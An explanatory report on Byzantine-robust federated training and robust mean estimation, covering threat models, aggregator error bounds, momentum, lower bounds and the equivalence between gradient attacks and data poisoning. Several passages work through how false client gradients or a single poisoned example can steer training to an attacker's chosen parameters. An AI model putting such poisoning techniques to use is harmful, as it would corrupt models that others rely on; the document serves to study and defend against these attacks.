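# Byzantine-robust mean estimation in high dimensions and the robust federated training of large models

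## What goes wrong when some clients send false gradients?

In federated training, many computers fit one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for mobile phones, which hold photos and typed messages that would be useful for training but are too private or too bulky to copy into a data centre. Each phone computes a correction to the model from its own data and sends only that correction to a central server, which averages the corrections it receives. Nothing in this scheme stops a phone from sending a false correction, whether because of a software bug or because someone wants to spoil the model. Byzantine-robust training is the study of how a server can combine the corrections so that a minority of false ones does limited damage.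 Statisticians call the core of this problem robust mean estimation, the task of finding the mean of a set of vectors when an adversary has replaced an unknown minority of them. Much of the difficulty for large models comes from the vectors having billions of coordinates.

### One round of training

A model with d parameters (adjustable numbers) is a point θ in d-dimensional space. A loss function measures how badly the model fits a set of examples, and the gradient of the loss at θ is the vector of its d slopes, one for each parameter. The gradient points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so training moves θ the opposite way.

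In each round the server sends θ to n clients. Client i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data and returns it. The server then averages the n gradients and takes a step against the average, with a learning rate γ that sets the length of the step:

θ_new = θ − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the number of examples it holds, and in their better-known variant a client takes several steps on its own before it reports. Either way, the server computes an average. Here n is the number of clients in the current round, which may be a small sample of those enrolled. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, describes populations of hundreds of millions of devices from which a server draws a few thousand at a time. When the clients are a handful of organisations, most take part in every round, and a single bad one has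 far more influence.

### One false vector

Suppose five clients are training a model with two parameters. Four are honest and send the gradients (5, 3), (1, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 2), whose average is (3, 1). The fifth sends (−27, −9). The average of all five is then (−3, −1), the exact opposite of the honest average, so the server moves the parameters in a direction that increases the honest clients' average loss. The fifth client could instead make the average (1000, 0) by sending (4988, −4).

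One client can move the average of n vectors to any target U by sending nU minus the sum of the other vectors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, so reweighting the clients in advance does not help. Adding more clients does not help either, because the false client can just send a longer vector.

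To exclude an outlier, such as a vector of length 5,000 among vectors shorter than 6, the server could pick the one submitted vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat this rule. Suppose that four honest clients send single numbers near 1 that add up to 4, one false client sends 96, and its partner sends 20. The six numbers add up to 120, so their mean is 20. Since the mean is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, the server picks the partner's 20. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that false vectors can also be inconspicuous, because clients that can see the model or the honest updates may be able to give their own messages a size and spread similar to those of the honest updates.

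### The Byzantine threat model

A client is Byzantine if it may send any vector, and honest if it follows the procedure. Let f be the number of Byzantine clients and ε = f/n their share. The example above has n = 5, f = 1, ε = 0.2 and d = 2. The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send any messages they like.

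The threat model assumes a powerful adversary. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the Byzantine clients know the server's rule, see every other client's vector and coordinate their own. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) also gives the faulty machines complete knowledge of the system. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) hide only the server's random numbers from the adversary and limit it to a feasible amount of computation. All these models assume an honest server. Some of the adversary's assumed knowledge is realistic, since the server has to send every client the current parameters. A rogue phone is less likely to be able to read the other phones' gradients. Researchers assume it can because a guarantee against this adversary also covers every weaker one, as well as ordinary malfunctions.

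The server does not know which clients are Byzantine. If it did, it could solve the problem by giving them zero weight. To check a gradient, the server would have to recompute it, but the data needed for that never leave the client.

The number of Byzantine clients must also stay below n/2. Suppose two clients send (0, 0) and two send (100, 0). The right answer is (0, 0) if the first pair is honest and (100, 0) if the second pair is. The server receives the same four vectors in both cases, so any output is at least 50 away from the right answer in one of them. This error grows in proportion to the distance between the pairs, so no method can bound it, even though the two honest clients agree perfectly.

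### Data poisoning

A weaker adversary controls only training examples. In this attack, called data poisoning, a corrupted client runs the prescribed computation correctly but on altered data, for instance with swapped labels. A Byzantine client could directly send any vector that poisoning produces. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves the converse for personalised federated learning, where each client ends up with its own model, by showing that an attacker can reproduce any gradient attack by poisoning.

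Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, address the objection that the Byzantine model is too pessimistic. Real devices have limited local information and cannot be all-knowing, so the drawbacks of defending against Byzantine clients might outweigh the benefits. For smooth losses whose gradient is large whenever the loss is far above its minimum, they showed that a Byzantine-robust method reaches a final training error of the same order as the best that any gradient-based method can guarantee against data poisoning, a weaker attack.

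That result concerns the fit to the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two threats differ in their effect on unseen data. It analyzes how far the trained model's loss can shift when one honest training example changes, for convex losses and an aggregation rule with optimal training error. Poisoning adds a term of order f/(n − f) to that shift. Once Byzantine clients make up a third of the total, they can add a term of at least order √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows without limit as f approaches n/2. The proof relies on a Byzantine client's ability to observe other clients' messages and change its own when a single honest example changes, whereas a poisoner must commit to a dataset before training begins.

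### What the server is trying to recover

The target in each round is the honest mean, the average of the vectors that the honest clients sent, which is (3, 1) in the example. A robust aggregator is a rule that replaces the plain average in the update. It takes all n vectors and returns a vector within a bounded distance of the honest mean, whatever the Byzantine clients send. Medians and trimmed means are the familiar candidates.

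The bound has to depend on how widely the honest vectors are scattered, because a false vector can go undetected among vectors that lie far apart. If the honest vectors are identical and in the majority, the answer is the vector that most clients send. Researchers measure the scatter in two ways, and the four honest vectors in the example can illustrate both.

| Honest vector | Deviation from (3, 1) | Squared distance from the mean | Squared distance along the diagonal (1, 1) |
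|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | (2, 2) | 8 | 8 |
| (1, −1) | (−2, −2) | 8 | 8 |
| (4, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Average | (0, 0) | 5 | 4 |

The total variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 5 in this example. The largest directional variance is the variance along the line on which the vectors vary most. Here it is 4, along the diagonal direction (1, 1), and the variance in the perpendicular direction is 1. Both the total and the largest directional variance can be computed from the covariance matrix, whose entry in row j and column k is the average product of the deviations in coordinates j and k. Its rows here are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). The sum of its diagonal entries (the trace) is the total variance, and its largest eigenvalue (the operator norm) is the largest directional variance. Each coordinate has a variance of only 2.5, so checking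 the coordinates separately would miss the variance of 4 along the diagonal direction.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) bound the aggregator's squared error by κ times the total variance, where the robustness coefficient κ is the smallest factor for which the bound holds. Because the server cannot tell which clients are honest, the bound must hold for every possible honest group of n − f clients. Boudou and colleagues use the same inequality with the largest directional variance in place of the total variance, and Lee and colleagues also measure error against the largest directional variance.

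The choice hardly matters in two dimensions, but it matters a great deal when the scatter spreads over many directions. Suppose the honest vectors vary equally along 1,000 perpendicular directions, with variance σ² along each. The total variance is 1,000σ² and the largest directional variance is σ². With a factor of 0.1, a guarantee based on the total variance allows an error of 10σ, while one based on the largest directional variance allows about 0.3σ. In general, the total variance is between one and d times the largest directional variance, and Lee and colleagues put d for modern networks above 2³⁰, roughly a billion. The number of clients also limits this ratio, because n − f vectors vary around their own mean in at most n − f − 1 independent directions. With 101 honest clients, the ratio cannot exceed 100, however large the model.

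### Why honest gradients differ

Part of the scatter is sampling noise. A client holds a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so its gradient is an estimate of what it would compute with unlimited data. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, calculate the error for the simplest case, in which the gradient from a single example has variance σ² in every direction. With d parameters and m examples, the client's gradient typically differs from its true value by σ√(d/m). For a billion parameters and a thousand examples, that is 1,000σ, even if all clients draw from the same source. The noise is probably worse for language data, because gradient norms there follow a power law. Honest clients occasionally send very long vectors, so length alone does not prove that a gradient is false.

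The rest of the variation among honest gradients comes from heterogeneity, meaning real differences between the clients' data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model that has to complete "my name is". Each user supplies a different name, and collecting more text from each user would not remove the difference. This makes Byzantine clients hard to detect, since the server can easily mistake a false gradient for one from an honest client with unusual data, or the reverse.

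In the 2024 analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues, sampling noise affects how many rounds the robust method needs, because clients can average out their own noise over time, while heterogeneity leaves an error proportional to f/n that further training can't remove.

To state bounds, one needs a limit on heterogeneity. The older convention was a single number G², which the total variance of the honest clients' exact gradients may not exceed at any θ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that this fails for something as basic as fitting a line by least squares. Let one client hold the example x = 1, y = 0 and another the example x = 0, y = 1, and let the model predict y as θx. The gradients are θ and 0, their mean is θ/2, and the total variance is θ²/4, which outgrows any fixed G² as θ moves away from zero. They therefore adopt a condition with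 two constants, already common in work on federated training without adversaries:

total variance ≤ G² + B² · (length of the honest mean gradient)², at every θ

The constant B allows disagreement to grow with the size of the honest mean gradient. G accounts for the disagreement that remains where that gradient is zero, which is the point training is meant to reach. The least-squares example satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

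Any robust aggregator has difficulty as training nears its goal, because the honest mean shrinks towards zero while the scatter around it may stay near G². An error that is small relative to the scatter can then still be larger than the gradient the server should follow. The rest of this report is therefore about how close a server can get to the honest mean, and whether that is close enough to train a good model.

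## Why does robust training come down to estimating a mean?

A server that can estimate the honest mean with bounded error can also train a model, up to a limit that depends on the size of the error. Conversely, a server with a training method that is robust for every loss function can use it to estimate means. These two reductions let researchers study a single list of vectors instead of many rounds of training in which the parameters keep changing.

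### From a good average to a trained model

Allouah and colleagues call an aggregator F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over the group S)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v, and x̄_S is the average of the group. This bound defines the robustness coefficient κ. It involves no probabilities because it has to hold for every list of vectors.

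The training method is ordinary gradient descent with F in place of the average. In each round every honest client computes the gradient on its whole dataset. The theorem needs two assumptions about the losses. The total variance of the honest gradients is at most G² at every θ, and the honest clients' average loss is smooth with some constant L, so that moving θ by a distance s changes the gradient by at most L·s. The aim is a point where the honest mean gradient is close to zero, because finding the lowest point of a non-convex loss is computationally intractable in general. With a learning rate of 1/L and T rounds, Allouah and colleagues' bound is

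‖honest mean gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (initial loss − lowest possible loss) / T

The bound applies to the model that the server picks at the end, which is the one where the aggregate was shortest.

Most of the proof is a short piece of algebra about one round. Let g be the honest mean gradient, r the aggregator's output and e = r − g the aggregation error. Smoothness limits how far the new loss can exceed a straight-line prediction:

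new loss − old loss ≤ −(g · r)/L + ‖r‖²/(2L)

Substituting r = g + e makes the terms in g · e cancel, which leaves

new loss − old loss ≤ (‖e‖² − ‖g‖²) / (2L)

The loss therefore falls in any round where the error is shorter than the honest gradient. Robustness keeps ‖e‖² below κG². When we sum the inequality over all T rounds, the left side becomes the total change in the loss, and the loss can fall by at most its initial value minus its lowest possible value. Rearranging shows that the average of ‖g‖² over the rounds is at most κG² + 2L · (initial loss − lowest possible loss)/T.

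The last step of the proof, from this average to the one model that the server picks, has a gap. It treats the honest gradient at that model as equal to the shortest aggregate, although the two can differ by an aggregation error. Using the triangle inequality closes the gap and increases 4κG² to 10κG², so the bound is still of order κG².

### The training plateau

The four honest gradients (5, 3), (1, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 2) have mean (3, 1) and total variance 5. An aggregator with κ = 0.5 therefore has a squared error of at most 2.5. This is less than the mean's squared length of 10, so the loss is certain to fall if the learning rate is 1/L. Suppose that after many rounds the honest mean has shrunk to (0.9, 0.3) while the clients disagree as much as before. The squared error can still be 2.5, but the mean's squared length is now only 0.9. The aggregate may then point in the wrong direction,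 and the theorem no longer guarantees that the loss will fall.

A model with a single parameter shows how training can get stuck. Let the honest loss be θ²/2, so that the honest gradient is θ, and suppose the Byzantine clients lower the aggregate by 0.5 in every round. The updates stop at θ = 0.5, where the aggregate is zero, even though the honest loss is lowest at θ = 0. If the server monitors only the aggregate, training will appear to have converged.

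Training plateaus because the honest gradient stops shrinking once it is about as long as the aggregation error. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) split the final error of a robust method into an optimisation error, which goes to zero as the clients compute more gradients, and a Byzantine error, which remains however long training lasts.

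In Allouah and colleagues' bound, the plateau falls if clients' data become more alike (smaller G) or the aggregator improves (smaller κ), though κ cannot go below a minimum that depends on f and n. If all honest clients have the same loss and compute exact gradients, G is zero and the plateau disappears, even with a mediocre aggregator.

### A robust aggregator as an inexact gradient

The proof uses only one fact about Byzantine clients, which is the bound on the error they cause. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, turn this observation into a general method. Optimisation theorists already study descent with gradients that are slightly wrong for whatever reason. One standard model is an inexact gradient oracle, a source of gradients whose squared error never exceeds

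ζ² + α · ‖true gradient‖²

ζ² is an absolute error that remains when the true gradient vanishes, and α scales a relative error that shrinks with the gradient. If the honest clients' heterogeneity is (G, B), their total variance is at most G² + B²‖g‖². The squared error of an (f, κ)-robust aggregator is at most κ times this variance, so the aggregator is an inexact gradient oracle with ζ² = κG² and α = κB².

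The proof is a one-line substitution, but it opens up a body of existing theorems. One of them concerns strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least some amount μ. For a learning rate γ of at most 1/L, and provided that κB² is below 1, it gives after K rounds

loss − lowest loss ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − κB²))ᴷ · (initial loss − lowest loss) + κG² / (μ(1 − κB²))

The first term decays exponentially and the second is the plateau. The constant B, which did not appear in the earlier theorem, slows training and raises the plateau. For instance, with κ = 0.1 and B² = 5, κB² is 0.5, which halves the guaranteed rate of progress and doubles the plateau. At κB² = 1, the error can be as large as the gradient, so Byzantine clients could cancel the gradient anywhere and the guarantee no longer holds. When G = 0 and κB² is below 1, there is no plateau, and training converges to the honest optimum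 despite the Byzantine clients. Honest clients' gradients can therefore differ greatly far from the optimum without making the final model worse, as long as they agree at the optimum.

Gaucher and colleagues find it surprising that this generic argument is enough to match the best possible final error up to a constant factor, at least when the share of Byzantine clients is small enough. With exact gradients, even a server that keeps track of which client sent what in earlier rounds can reduce the error by at most a constant factor.

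The inexact-gradient view also led Gaucher and colleagues to methods that need fewer rounds of communication with all participating clients. Plain gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number L/μ, whereas accelerated methods, which combine information from successive steps, need only about √(L/μ). For a condition number of 10,000, that is roughly a hundredfold reduction, ignoring constants. They proved that an accelerated method reaches a plateau of the same order as gradient descent's if κB² is below about √(μ/L), which is 0.01 in this example. Previous analyses of acceleration under the same kind of relative error required κB² to be 0.0001 or less.

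Plain gradient descent needs only κB² < 1, so the accelerated method still tolerates fewer Byzantine clients. In the worst case, B² is on the order of the condition number, and the tolerated share is about one client in 10,000 for gradient descent and one in a million for the accelerated method. Shi and colleagues had also proposed an accelerated method, for the case B = 0. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the original analysis of that method's aggregation error was mistaken, and a corrected analysis exists but is not yet public.

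The server can also save rounds if it has a small dataset of its own, or one trusted client, whose loss resembles the honest clients' average loss. It can then do much of the optimisation itself between rounds and use the aggregated gradient only to correct for the difference between the two losses. The number of rounds depends on the difference in curvature between them, which can be far less than L.

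Gaucher and colleagues tested these methods by training a logistic regression model to recognise handwritten digits. With 40 honest clients and one Byzantine client, the training loss levelled off above its minimum, as the theory predicts. In wider tests, the plateau rose with the share of Byzantine clients and the heterogeneity of the data. The method with a proxy loss at the server was about as robust as gradient descent and much faster, while the accelerated methods were less robust than both. Because this is a small convex problem, the results support the theory where its assumptions hold but are weak evidence about large neural networks.

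### Noisy gradients and client momentum

So far each client has computed its gradient on all its data. In practice clients usually take a small random batch in each round, because a full pass over the data takes much more computation. The resulting gradient is correct on average but noisy. If σ² bounds the variance of this noise, the vectors that honest clients send have a total variance of up to about G² + σ², and the aggregation error can grow to κ(G² + σ²).

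Without Byzantine clients, this noise would matter little, because random errors in successive rounds tend to cancel. But Byzantine clients can push in the same direction every round, and the noise lets them do so without standing out. Suppose that every honest client has the same true gradient, 0.1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With κ = 0.1, the Byzantine clients may be able to shift the aggregate by √0.1 ≈ 0.32 in each round. That is about three times the true gradient, enough to move the model in the wrong direction even though the honest clients' true gradients are identical.

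Client momentum reduces the noise before aggregation. Instead of its latest gradient, client i sends a running average

mᵢ(t) = β · mᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − β) · gᵢ(t)

with β between 0 and 1. If the true gradient hardly changes, the variance of the noise in this average settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times its original value. For β = 0.99 that is about one two-hundredth. In the example the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, the Byzantine clients can shift the aggregate by only about 0.02, and a gradient of 0.1 gets through. It matters that the averaging happens separately for each client. If the server smoothed the aggregates instead, a bias that repeated itself in every round would survive.

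The drawback of momentum is that the running average contains gradients from earlier values of θ, which are useful only if θ has not moved far since. A longer memory therefore calls for smaller steps. Allouah and colleagues choose β and the learning rate together, with β moving towards 1 and the learning rate towards 0 as the planned number of rounds T grows. In their theorem for noisy gradients, the expected squared length of the honest gradient is at most 36κG² plus a noise term proportional to σ/√T and terms that vanish faster. The noise therefore no longer contributes to the plateau, but it slows training from a rate of 1/T to 1/√T. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for exact gradients, because it holds only on average over the random batches and the random choice of the final model.

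Adding honest clients reduces the noise term, but only down to a level that depends on κ. Shi and colleagues showed that methods built on a robust aggregator cannot avoid this limit. The number of gradients they need for a given accuracy includes a term that grows with the noise, the share of Byzantine clients and the aggregator's error factor, and adding clients does not reduce this term.

Gaucher and colleagues point out that, when gradients are noisy, no method can reach the optimal error unless the server can track clients' identities over time. This is easy when a dozen hospitals take part in every round, but when the server samples a few phones from a vast population, most of them will not return often enough for it to build a useful running average.

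### From a trained model to a good average

For the opposite reduction, suppose that someone has n vectors x₁, …, xₙ, of which an adversary has corrupted f, and wants the mean x̄ of the honest ones. The only available tool is a robust training method. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, give client i the loss

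‖θ − xᵢ‖²

The gradient of this loss is 2(θ − xᵢ). Averaged over the honest clients it is 2(θ − x̄), which is zero only at θ = x̄. A training method that makes the honest gradient small therefore has to bring θ close to the honest mean. The corrupted vectors cause no extra difficulty, because each one produces a client that sends gradients of a false loss, and a robust method already has to tolerate clients that send arbitrary vectors.

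An error bound for training gives an error bound for mean estimation with the same constant. Two clients' gradients differ by twice the difference between their vectors, whatever θ is, so G² is four times the total variance V of the honest vectors, and B = 0. If training guarantees that the squared norm of the honest gradient is at most cG² for some constant c, then 4‖θ − x̄‖² ≤ 4cV. The final θ therefore estimates the honest mean with a squared error of at most cV, which makes the training method an aggregator with robustness coefficient c.

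When the aggregator F is a trimmed mean or a median, training on these losses gives the same result as applying F directly to x₁, …, xₙ. Shifting or scaling the inputs to these rules shifts or scales the output in the same way, so the aggregate of the vectors 2(θ − xᵢ) is 2(θ − F(x₁, …, xₙ)). Since L is 2 here, the learning rate 1/L is one half, and a single step from any starting point gives exactly F(x₁, …, xₙ).

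A limit on mean estimation is therefore also a limit on training. If every estimator has at least a certain error on some list of vectors, then every training method falls short by a corresponding amount on some collection of losses, so no guarantee for all smooth losses with heterogeneity G can beat that limit.

This proves that a class of problems is hard by showing that it contains at least one hard member, so training a given neural network on given clients' data may still be easier. The quadratic problem has only one correct θ, and an error of a given size raises the loss equally in every direction. In a neural network, some large changes to θ have no effect. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections can move θ a long way without changing a single prediction. The gradients that real clients send also need not resemble the worst-case vectors in an impossibility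 proof. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, applies the reduction to large models and makes the weaker claim that secure training is "unlikely to be easier" than mean estimation.

### Training without a server

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* studies a harder setting, in which there is no trusted server. Each client keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges vectors directly with the others. Byzantine clients can send different vectors to different recipients, and messages may arrive after arbitrary delays. Besides estimating a mean, the honest clients have to end up with nearly the same estimate. Otherwise their models will drift apart, and a gradient computed at one model may be useless for improving another.

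El-Mhamdi and colleagues define a task called averaging agreement that includes both requirements. Each honest client starts with one vector and finishes with another. Let D be the largest distance between any two honest clients' starting vectors. A method achieves C-averaging agreement if, for any whole number N chosen in advance, the honest clients' final vectors are at most D/2ᴺ apart and their average is within C · D of the average of the honest clients' starting vectors. If the method uses randomness, the bounds apply to the expected squared distances. For example, with D = 8, C = 0.25 and N = 3, the final vectors are at most 1 apart, and their average is within 2 of the starting average.

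Older notions of agreement are stricter than averaging agreement. Consensus requires identical outputs, which is impossible to guarantee when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Approximate agreement allows small differences but requires every output to stay inside the convex hull of the honest inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them. This needs more than f(d + 2) clients, so with a billion parameters, tolerating a single Byzantine client would require over a billion honest ones. Averaging agreement drops the convex hull requirement and only requires outputs to be close to the mean. El-Mhamdi and colleagues achieve it with a method based on trimmed means whenever n is greater than 3f.

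In each training round, the clients run averaging agreement twice. The first run averages their gradients, with N growing slowly so that the remaining disagreement falls in inverse proportion to the round number. After taking a step, the clients run it again on their parameters to halve the distance between their models. With a trusted server they would not need the second run, because they would all start each round from the same θ. The method handles noise by increasing the batch size rather than by using momentum. Small batches suffice early on, when the gradients are large, and the batches grow as training approaches its goal.

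The paper proves that this kind of training is equivalent to averaging agreement. Let K be the largest difference between two honest clients' gradients at the same θ. A method for C-averaging agreement yields models at whose average the honest gradient has a root-mean-square length of at most about C · K. Conversely, the quadratic losses turn a training method with that guarantee into averaging agreement with nearly the same C. Because C stays nearly the same in both directions, impossibility results carry over without getting weaker. For example, El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that averaging agreement is impossible when n is at most 3f and messages can take arbitrarily long, so robust training is also impossible under those conditions.

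Allouah and colleagues prove that the error of an (f, κ)-robust aggregator is at most √(κ/2) times the largest distance between two honest vectors. With a trusted server, an aggregator with κ = 0.5 therefore gives averaging agreement with C = 0.5. The total variance is usually more informative than the largest distance, because one unusual client among a hundred honest ones can determine the largest distance by itself but adds only about a hundredth of its squared distance to the total variance.

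### Poisoned data

In linear regression, a client that only poisons its data can have as much power over the average at a given θ as a Byzantine client. It still computes true gradients, but a single false example can produce any gradient at that θ. The loss on an example with inputs x and label y is (θ · x − y)², and its gradient is 2(θ · x − y)x. To send a vector v, the attacker sets x = v and y = θ · v − 1/2.

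Poisoned data stay fixed while θ changes from round to round, which makes the attack harder, but convexity can remove this difficulty. Suppose that four honest clients each have the loss (θ − 1)², that the server uses the plain average, and that an attacker wants training to end at θ = 5. The honest gradients there are 8 each, or 32 in total, so the attacker needs a gradient of −32. One example with x = 1 and the label 21 has the loss (θ − 21)², whose gradient at θ = 5 is −32. The sum of the five losses is strictly convex, so the gradients sum to zero only at θ = 5, and training with a suitable learning rate ends there whatever path θ takes. A Byzantine client could choose a different gradient each round, but this would give it no advantage over the fixed example in reaching θ = 5.

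In 2022, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved a more general version of this argument for personalised learning. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it, this equivalence theorem covers linear and logistic regression under assumptions that include convexity, and the poisoned dataset leads to approximately the same global model as the gradient attack. Under these conditions, protecting a model against poisoned data is as hard as protecting gradient aggregation, so the limits of robust mean estimation apply to both.

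The theorem does not extend to neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Training a neural network can end at many different parameters depending on the path it takes, so a fixed set of poisoned data may not lead it to the ones the attacker wants.

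## How small can the error be, whatever the method?

If half the clients are Byzantine, the vectors the server receives can fit two honest groups with different means, and no method can bound the error. With fewer Byzantine clients, the two possible honest groups overlap, so a method can bound the error but still cannot be right for both groups. This limit also applies to training, because a training method that works for all losses can be used to estimate means.

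### Ninety zeros and ten ones

Suppose 100 clients each send a single number, and the server knows that ten of them are Byzantine. Ninety clients send 0 and ten send 1. If the ten clients that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest mean is 0. If those ten are honest and ten of the clients that sent 0 are Byzantine, the honest group has eighty zeros and ten ones, and its mean is 1/9. The server receives the same hundred numbers in both cases, so it cannot tell which mean is correct.

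This gives a lower bound on the robustness coefficient κ. If the ninety zeros are the honest group, their variance is zero, so an (f, κ)-robust aggregator must return exactly 0, however large κ is. If the honest group is the mixed one, the squared error of that output is 1/81. The variance of the mixed group is 1/9 · 8/9 = 8/81, so κ must be at least 1/8.

For general n and f, the mixed group has mean f/(n − f) and variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared mean by the variance gives the bound that Allouah and colleagues proved in *Fixing by Mixing*:

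κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

The right side equals ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the Byzantine share, so adding clients does not lower the bound if the share stays the same. The bound is about 0.01 for one Byzantine client in a hundred. It reaches 1 when a third of the clients are Byzantine, so no aggregator can then guarantee an error smaller than the standard deviation of the honest vectors. It is 24.5 with 49 Byzantine clients out of 100, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half.

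The proof relies on a group with no variance, and a server that returned 1/18 as a compromise would be off by only 1/18 in both cases. A slightly different list gives the same bound without a zero-variance group. Let ten clients send −1, eighty send 0 and ten send 1, and suppose that either the ten clients sending −1 or the ten sending 1 are Byzantine. The two possible honest means are then 1/9 and −1/9, and both honest groups have variance 8/81. Any output is at least 1/9 from one of the means, so its squared error there is at least 1/81, which is 0.125 times the variance. Choosing the output at random does not help, because the expected distances to the two means still add up to at least 2/9, so one of them is at least 1/9.

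The bound has the right order of magnitude. Allouah and colleagues show that the trimmed mean, which discards the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, has a κ of at most

6 · f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

For n = 100 and f = 10 this is 0.84, so the best possible κ lies somewhere between 0.125 and 0.84.

This argument holds even if Byzantine clients do nothing suspicious, so watching them for longer would not expose them. Outside information could, because a server with a few trusted examples of its own might be able to identify which of the two groups is plausible, and then the argument no longer applies.

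### Vectors of limited length

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the same idea for vectors whose length is at most some known Δ, that is, vectors in a ball of radius Δ around the origin. Let u be a vector of length 1. Suppose that n − f clients send −Δu and the other f send Δu. If the clients that sent −Δu are the honest ones, the honest mean is −Δu. If f of them are Byzantine instead, the honest group contains n − 2f copies of −Δu and f copies of Δu, and its mean is

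−Δu + (2f/(n − f)) · Δu

The two means are 2fΔ/(n − f) apart. By the triangle inequality, any output therefore has an error of at least

fΔ/(n − f)

for one of the groups. With n = 100 and f = 10 this is Δ/9. The theorem in the paper gives a squared error of f²Δ²/(2(n − f)²), which is only half of what its proof establishes.

A very simple method comes close to this limit. The server shortens every vector longer than Δ to length Δ, which is called clipping, and then averages all n vectors. Clipping leaves the honest vectors unchanged. If x̄ is the honest mean and b̄ is the mean of the clipped Byzantine vectors, the error is

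‖((n − f)x̄ + f·b̄)/n − x̄‖ = (f/n) · ‖b̄ − x̄‖ ≤ 2fΔ/n

because neither mean can be longer than Δ. This upper bound is less than twice the lower bound. In the example, clipping guarantees an error of at most 0.2Δ, and no method can guarantee less than about 0.11Δ.

So if the server knows only the maximum length of the honest vectors, it cannot do much better than clipping. It usually knows or can assume more. Suppose all ninety honest clients send the same vector of length Δ and the ten Byzantine clients send its opposite. The clipped average is off by the full 0.2Δ, whereas a coordinate-wise median is exactly right. Unlike a bound based on Δ, a bound based on the variance of the honest vectors captures this difference, because that variance is zero here.

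### Where the dimension enters

In both constructions all the vectors lie on a single line, and neither bound depends on the number of parameters d. The example with ninety zeros and ten ones is just as hard for a model with a billion parameters as for a model with one. With a billion parameters, the zero vector and u replace 0 and 1.

On a line, the total variance equals the largest directional variance, so the lower bound f/(n − 2f) also holds for guarantees that use the largest directional variance. When honest vectors vary in many directions, a guarantee based on the total variance allows a much larger error than one based on the largest directional variance. The lower bound does not show that this extra error is unavoidable, because its hard case has all the variance in one direction.

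The ball bound depends on d only through Δ. A vector whose d coordinates are each about 1 in size has a length of about √d, so a ball that contains such vectors must grow with the model, and fΔ/(n − f) grows with it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their warning about trillion-parameter models on this growth. But in the hard case, some honest clients must send the exact opposite of what most other honest clients send in every coordinate. The variance of the honest vectors along the one direction in which these groups differ is then proportional to d. Honest vectors can be just as long without disagreeing so strongly in any one direction, and the theorem does not show that a large error is unavoidable for them.

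### Honest vectors drawn at random

The lists above are worst cases, and the error may be smaller on ordinary data. To study this, statisticians assume that the honest vectors are independent draws from a probability distribution with mean μ, and they try to estimate μ. In the standard model, the adversary inspects all n draws and then replaces up to εn of them. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) call this model strong contamination in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*.

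Some assumption about the distribution is necessary. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of distributions on the real line whose mean x has probability ε and is the only point with positive probability. Without an adversary, one can find the mean by drawing until a value appears twice, because only x can repeat. An adversary that controls a share ε of the sample can replace the copies of x with any other values, which removes all information about the mean.

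Under milder assumptions the error is bounded, but it does not go to zero as the sample grows. If two distributions agree except on a share ε of their probability, the adversary can make a sample from one look like a sample from the other, so the smallest achievable error depends on how far apart their means can be. Moving probability ε from the centre to a distance t shifts the mean by about εt, so the gap between the means depends on how far from the centre the assumptions allow that much probability to lie.

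Suppose first that we know only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, an assumption called bounded covariance. Probability ε at distance t contributes εt² to the variance, so t can be as large as σ/√ε, and the mean can shift by εt = σ√ε. This happens in the example of zeros and ones, where the ten honest values of 1 are about 2.8 standard deviations from the mean of the mixed group, and the server cannot determine whether they are honest.

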